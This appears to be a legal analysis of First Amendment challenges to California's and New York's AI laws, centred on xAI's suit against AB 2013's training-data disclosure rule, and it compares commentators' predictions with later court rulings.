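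The ban on misleading statements limits what a developer chooses to say rather than compelling it to speak. If an executive writes in a newspaper that the company's model could never help anyone build a weapon, the state could seek a penalty. Misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection, so California would argue that the article is commercial speech. It could cite *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public replies to criticism of its factories as commercial speech because Nike was describing its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding it.

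If the article isn't commercial speech, the clause is vulnerable because good faith alone is no excuse. An executive who sincerely but unreasonably believes that AI risk is nonsense could violate the law by saying so. Because the subject is so publicly debated, a court might require proof of intent or recklessness, much as CalChamber's coalition wanted. The clause also affects the required summaries. California can say that a skeptical developer is free to write that it sees no danger, but the developer risks liability if a judge later finds that view unreasonable.

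Following a framework is conduct. If a developer promises to test a model before release and doesn't, the state punishes the failure to test. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) lists the broader issue of the line between speech and conduct among the subjects of the January hearing in the business groups' case against the climate laws. A duty to test regulates behavior directly, whereas a disclosure law doesn't become a conduct rule just because the state hopes that companies will change their behavior. California has similarly required websites to post a privacy policy and comply with it since 2004.

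Even so, enforcing these promises affects what companies write. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise as little as possible, in vague terms, since every specific commitment creates a way to break the law. If frameworks get vaguer as a result, the public learns less from them, and California would have a harder time showing a court that requiring their publication is worth the burden on speech.

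## How the predictions compare with later events

SB 1047 never became law, so no court could rule on it. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but no free speech ruling on either has emerged. Most predictions about the three laws therefore remain untested. The best evidence comes from cases about related laws, especially xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law on training data disclosure.

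Some of these predictions are really legal arguments about how a judge ought to rule. A ruling shows whether a forecast of the outcome was right, but a ruling that goes against a legal argument may show only that the judge disagreed with it.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued in June 2024 that courts ought to uphold SB 1047. Paradis also argued for what courts ought to do when he wrote that July that laws aimed at language models "warrant" strict scrutiny, but he relied on existing cases and evidently expected judges to follow them. Hedger presented NetChoice's claim about RAISE as a reading of existing law, in a letter meant to persuade a governor. Rinehart's statement in May 2024 that much of SB 1047 was "probably illegal" was a forecast, though he gave little support for it.

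### SB 1047 after the veto

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 didn't confirm anyone's view of whether the bill violated the First Amendment. His stated reasons weren't about speech, and even a private belief that the bill was unconstitutional would have been only one politician's opinion. The veto also kept federal courts from ruling on the bill, because they decide disputes over laws that somebody can enforce, and SB 1047 never became law.

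The Third Circuit's February 2026 decision on 3D-printed gun files gives some indirect support to Salib and his co-authors' view that a file gets no First Amendment protection just because it consists of code. They also argued that SB 1047 would pass the O'Brien test even if weights were partly expressive, but the ruling doesn't support that argument.

No court has tested Paradis's theory on a law that limits the release of a language model. The AB 2013 case comes close to such a test, because that law requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and Paradis thinks choosing the data is an editorial act. xAI's lawyers cited *Hurley* and *Moody*, two of the main cases on editorial choice, in the First Amendment section of their request for an injunction, but the trial judge still applied intermediate scrutiny.

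The ruling suggests that a developer can't get strict scrutiny merely by showing that a law concerns its training data. It doesn't refute Paradis, because requiring a publisher to list the poets in an anthology is much milder than banning the sale of the anthology, and a judge could apply different tests to the two.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law covers models released since January 1, 2022, including free ones, and applies to companies of any size. It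 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, it asked for a preliminary injunction on January 16, 2026, and California filed its opposition on February 2.

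The request, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), makes three constitutional claims:

- The law compels speech, depending on content and viewpoint, and fails strict scrutiny. Even under a milder test it fails, because it does little for consumers.
- The law takes xAI's trade secrets without paying for them, which violates the Fifth Amendment.
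- The law is too vague, because it doesn't make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail a developer must give.

All three rest on xAI's claim that consumers care how well a model performs, not what went into it, and that only its rivals have the skill and motive to study the details in the summaries. That is plausible for most chatbot users, but less convincing for an artist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her drawings, or for a business worried about copyright. Even so, they might not learn much from a high-level summary.

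xAI argued that AB 2013 violates its speech rights as applied to the company, and challenged the law on its face only for vagueness. A ruling for xAI on the speech claim would not automatically protect other developers, though they would quickly ask for the same treatment.

### The March 2026 ruling

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles and Riverside denied the injunction. Sokhansanj and Arnold give the fullest account of his reasoning. Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people compare the AI models on the market and so relate to an "actual or potential" transaction.

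xAI had argued that California's real aim was to root out certain kinds of bias in AI, which would make the law politically controversial. Its evidence was a passage in the state Senate's analysis of the bill. Bernal rejected the argument because the passage came from a supporter's testimony, not from a legislator or the statute, and because the law doesn't require developers to disclose anything about bias.

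Of the two tests for commercial speech, Bernal then chose Central Hudson over the more lenient Zauderer. He suggested that the disclosures might well be factual and uncontroversial, which would normally lead to Zauderer. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, and he thought this case was "even further afield" from that setting.

California wanted a different test, but under Central Hudson it must show that the law doesn't demand more speech than necessary. Bernal thought it was too early to decide that, because nobody yet knew how much detail a "high level summary" needs. The law stayed in force because xAI had not shown that it would probably win, but Bernal warned that the company could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case went on.

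The ruling partly bears out a forecast in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj 2026), published in January for the Institute for Law & AI. Sokhansanj expected xAI's claims to face "significant hurdles." He saw little merit in the company's argument that the exemptions for security and defense systems made the law discriminatory, and he pointed out, as Bernal later did, that the statute requires no reporting on bias. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which made it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would destroy valuable secrets.

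Sokhansanj also identified the xAI argument that mattered most for other laws, which was that courts should confine Zauderer to advertising that deceives consumers, or at least to speech that proposes a transaction. He wrote that accepting this would call SB 53 and RAISE into question, along with common disclosure rules in finance, the environment and health. The Supreme Court had recently declined to hear a case on cigarette warnings that would have let it reconsider the subject. Bernal didn't adopt xAI's position outright, but he accepted enough of it to deny California the lenient Zauderer test. The January forecast correctly predicted who would win the first round but was less accurate about the court's reasoning.

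### The appeal and the November hearing

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the rest of the case. In July, the company's opponents were fairly confident. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, who expected the courts to lean California's way. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, put xAI's chance of winning at "probably pretty low." Both groups had joined a brief supporting California, so neither man was a neutral forecaster. MacKenzie also had a reason to stress the danger, since he was explaining why his group was spending effort on the case.

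In their brief, as Transformer describes it, the groups argued in part that California clearly has an interest in the information because there is so much pressure to regulate AI. They offered their own long list of signatories as evidence. This argument is weaker than their confidence suggests, because wide support for a law doesn't show that it advances a substantial interest without compelling more speech than necessary.

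California argued in its brief that the summaries required by its data disclosure law are "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between AI models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Popular AI reports that the state's lawyers also said xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

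California also argued that the summaries help people work out where a model's biases and limitations come from. That is reasonable information to give consumers, but it gives xAI some support for the argument Bernal rejected, because the company can now say that the state itself connects the law to bias. California's best answer is still the law's text, which requires developers to describe what is in the data but not to say whether the result is fair.

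The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites a Reuters report. Her question may reflect a worry about future laws as well as this one, but a single question is poor evidence of how she will vote. The court had not published a decision by November 28.

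Earlier cases give some reason to doubt the advocates' confidence. California won before the trial judge in both *X Corp. v. Bonta* and the climate disclosure case, then lost the first entirely and the second partly on appeal, so its victory in March is a weak guide to the outcome. But the climate ruling of November 9 also helps California, because the majority treated a company's factual reports about its own operations as commercial speech. Published Ninth Circuit opinions generally bind later three-judge panels, so the judges who heard xAI nine days later will have to address that ruling.

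If the court grants a rehearing by a larger panel, it could withdraw the opinion, as it did in *Bernstein*. WilmerHale put the deadline for requesting a rehearing at around November 23.

### The forecast that has held up best

In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold suggested that judges were warier of compelled statements of judgment than of compelled statements of fact. Five months later, the panel in the climate case divided the duties California had imposed in much the same way.

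WilmerHale quotes a passage from Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion that is close to the Institute's advice. She upheld the requirement that companies report their own emissions partly because it doesn't make them "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. SB 261, by contrast, made companies answer what she called "a speculative and contested policy question." Judge Mark Bennett agreed with only part of the result.

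The forecast deserves some credit, but the judges had already discussed the distinction at the January hearing, so an attentive lawyer could have made the same forecast. Sokhansanj and Arnold were also describing a tendency, and advising legislators how to deal with it, more than predicting the result of a particular case.

Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the climate ruling a setback for the state and a partial victory for the business groups. Morrison Foerster told its clients that the court had left the core emissions disclosures in place. Both are correct, so a forecast that the court would simply uphold the laws, or simply strike them down, would have been half wrong.

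SB 53 could easily divide a court the same way, so a prediction is useful only if it is about a particular duty. Much of the commentary on frontier AI laws isn't that specific. NetChoice's letter came closer than most, because Hedger attacked one requirement.

### How a ruling on AB 2013 would affect SB 53 and RAISE

xAI wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, and that would do the most damage. AB 2013 asks for plain facts about a product that people can buy. If those facts aren't commercial speech, a safety framework almost certainly isn't either, and California would have to defend most of SB 53's public reporting under the hardest test. Transformer reports a fear that nearly any disclosure law, about AI or anything else, could then be at risk.

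The climate ruling makes that outcome less likely, because the judges would have to explain why a company's report on its own training data is less commercial than a report on its own emissions. xAI could argue that investors use emissions figures to price shares, while few customers read dataset summaries. But choosing between two chatbots is a more ordinary commercial decision than judging how carbon emissions might affect a company's returns, and California needs to show only that the information is relevant to that choice.

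The judges could instead approve Bernal's use of Central Hudson and leave the law in force. The climate panel took that route with the emissions reports. This would help California defend some parts of SB 53 more than others:

- The transparency report is the closest match. A customer can use a list of supported languages, intended uses and restrictions to compare models, which is the purpose Bernal accepted for AB 2013.
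- A safety framework is a harder case. A bank or hospital might ask how a developer guards its model weights before signing a contract, but few people will choose a chatbot that way. California would do better to rely on public safety and show how publication serves it.
- The confidential summaries about internal use get almost no help, since a customer can't compare documents that only the state sees.
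- The published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments would remain vulnerable, since a ruling on training data would say little about predictions.

xAI might also win under Central Hudson, if it persuaded the judges that the summaries don't help consumers. This would harm SB 53 less than it seems to. California passed SB 53 mainly to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so the fact that shoppers ignore a document wouldn't make it useless. SB 53's redactions and revenue threshold also make its burden easier to defend. Still, after such a loss, California would be unwise to defend SB 53 without evidence that disclosure changes what developers do.

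The states would benefit most from a holding that Zauderer covers factual product disclosures generally. The Knight First Amendment Institute is asking for a similarly relaxed standard. Such a holding would remove the objection that SB 53 isn't about deceptive advertising. California would still have to show that each disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, so the dispute over risk assessments would continue.

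The judges could also rule narrowly, by saying that it is too early to decide how much detail AB 2013 requires or by relying on trade secrets or vagueness. Sokhansanj notes that the redactions SB 53 allows reduce the risk of a trade secret claim. RAISE might be more exposed to a vagueness claim, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and xAI objects that AB 2013 doesn't say how much detail is enough.

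Even a sweeping decision in xAI's suit would bind only the federal courts in the Ninth Circuit. If xAI won, a challenger to RAISE would certainly quote the decision, but judges in New York would still follow the Second Circuit's approach, which is more lenient toward laws requiring factual disclosures. *Transformer*'s title says that the suit could kill all AI transparency laws, but that would happen only if the Supreme Court or several other appeals courts sided with xAI.

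A court could also strike down one of SB 53's duties and leave the rest in force. In the climate case, Morrison Foerster explains, the trial judge must now decide whether SB 253's invalid requirement can be separated from its valid ones. If it can't, the judge could block the whole law. SB 53's severability clause should make that question easier for California.

### The executive order and the suits against Colorado and Minnesota

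In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to identify such laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by making AI developers disclose or report information. It also directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

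The order directs officials to identify state laws that violate the First Amendment by requiring disclosures. It doesn't declare SB 53 or the RAISE Act unconstitutional, or claim that every required report violates the First Amendment, so whether either law does remains unresolved. A president also can't repeal a state law by executive order. If a federal disclosure standard eventually preempted SB 53, that wouldn't show that SB 53 had violated freedom of speech.

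Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, suggested that federal officials might attack the RAISE Act as compelled speech. The firm has an interest in the subject because one of its lawyers signed xAI's motion against AB 2013. The order made the suggestion reasonable, but federal officials have concentrated on other targets. In July 2026, the administration published a proposal against state laws that it said push AI toward an ideology. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination," which Colorado had already repealed.

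xAI had sued Colorado over that law in April. The case might have tested whether a state can regulate what AI systems produce in order to prevent discrimination, but the repeal left a court with little reason to decide. It would be a mistake to count the repeal as a victory for xAI's constitutional theory. Colorado had postponed the law in 2025, months before xAI sued, because legislators and businesses were already arguing about its cost and how it would work.

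The Justice Department then sided with xAI against Minnesota. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page in AI Challenge Watch's tracker of suits against state AI laws, describes the dispute over the state's ban on technology that turns ordinary images of people into realistic nude ones, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and argued that it restricts speech based on content. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported the department's filing in August.

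The trial judge denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after Minnesota enacted the law before suing. The judge also found no irreparable harm and, according to AI Challenge Watch, didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day. In October, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that the company had blocked enforcement. If so, an appeals court probably granted the block after the September ruling, but the report's claim that enforcement was blocked before the ban took effect doesn't match the docket.

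The Minnesota case shows that the federal government is willing to support an AI company against a state in court. But it doesn't confirm Davis Wright Tremaine's suggestion, because a ban on making certain images is very different from a duty to publish a safety framework. The suggestion is also hard to disprove, since the firm suggested only that officials "may" act, and they could still act against RAISE after it takes effect.

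### The lack of lawsuits against SB 53 and RAISE

Neither Sokhansanj and Arnold in June 2026 nor Transformer in July mentions a free speech suit against SB 53 or RAISE. Both discuss the AB 2013 case as a threat to those laws, which suggests that nobody was already suing over them. No later suit has come to light, although a recent filing could have attracted little notice.

xAI's behavior gives some support to the idea that the companies' lawyers think the laws are valid. AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect on the same day, but xAI asked the court to block only AB 2013. Its motion cites the company's own *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated December 30, 2025, the day after xAI sued. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a document of that kind. xAI sued three states over AI laws but apparently decided to tolerate SB 53, at least for now.

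But developers may have reasons not to sue that don't depend on what the First Amendment means. They had published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so a lawsuit would save them little work and might look bad. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is small compared with the revenue of the companies it covers. Some developers may support the law, as Anthropic did. Others may be waiting to see whether xAI wins a useful precedent at its own expense.

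There is even less evidence on RAISE, because companies often sue just before a law takes effect and RAISE has not reached that point. xAI sued California and Minnesota within a week of the challenged laws' effective dates. On that schedule, a challenge to RAISE would be filed in the last days of December 2026.

A developer that waits too long to sue may have trouble getting a preliminary injunction. The Minnesota judge thought a three-month delay suggested the harm wasn't urgent, and a developer that has complied with SB 53 for eleven months would have to explain why it needs an injunction now. New York's governor signed the final RAISE text in March, so a suit in late December would face a similar objection. A developer that delays could still press its constitutional claim at a full trial, or wait until the state seeks a penalty and raise the First Amendment as a defense, as Ronald Freedman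 did when Maryland prosecuted him over his film.

Amendments are no better as evidence of whether a prediction was right. After NetChoice objected to the first RAISE text in a letter, New York dropped the requirement for "reasonable protections" against critical harm and the ban on risky deployment. The legislature may have accepted NetChoice's point about compelled opinions, but it may equally have been responding to the letter's other objections or trying to match SB 53. The amendment also makes NetChoice's prediction harder to check, since a future ruling on the 2026 text wouldn't show whether the prediction was right about the 2025 text.

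### Predictions and outcomes

In the table, "untested" means that no court has decided the point, even where a ruling on another law gives one side some support.

| Who | Prediction or argument | Forecast or legal argument | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | May and September 2024: SB 1047 probably violates the First Amendment | Forecast | Newsom vetoed the bill for other reasons | Untested |
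| Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein | June 2024: courts should uphold SB 1047 | Legal argument | Veto; the Third Circuit's gun file ruling gives some support on weights | Untested |
| Paradis | July 2024: laws aimed at language models warrant strict scrutiny | Legal argument, with an implied forecast | Veto; Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to a different kind of law | Untested |
| Hedger, for NetChoice | June 2025: RAISE compels opinions, like the law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Legal argument | New York replaced the text; the climate ruling supports the objection to risk assessments but not to factual reports | Untested |
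| Davis Wright Tremaine | Federal officials may attack RAISE as compelled speech | Forecast | The administration opposed laws in Colorado and Minnesota instead | Untested |
| Sokhansanj | January 2026: xAI's claims against AB 2013 face significant hurdles | Forecast | Bernal denied the injunction but declined to apply Zauderer | Borne out so far on the result |
| Sokhansanj | January 2026: accepting xAI's limits on Zauderer would put SB 53 and RAISE in question | Conditional forecast | Bernal accepted part of xAI's argument; no court has applied it to either law | Untested |
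| Sokhansanj and Arnold | June 2026: judges are warier of compelled judgments than of compelled facts | Forecast drawn from earlier cases | The climate panel allowed reports of a company's own emissions and rejected risk reports | Borne out in the climate case |
| Rashkovich and MacKenzie | July 2026: xAI will probably lose | Forecast | The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28 | Untested |
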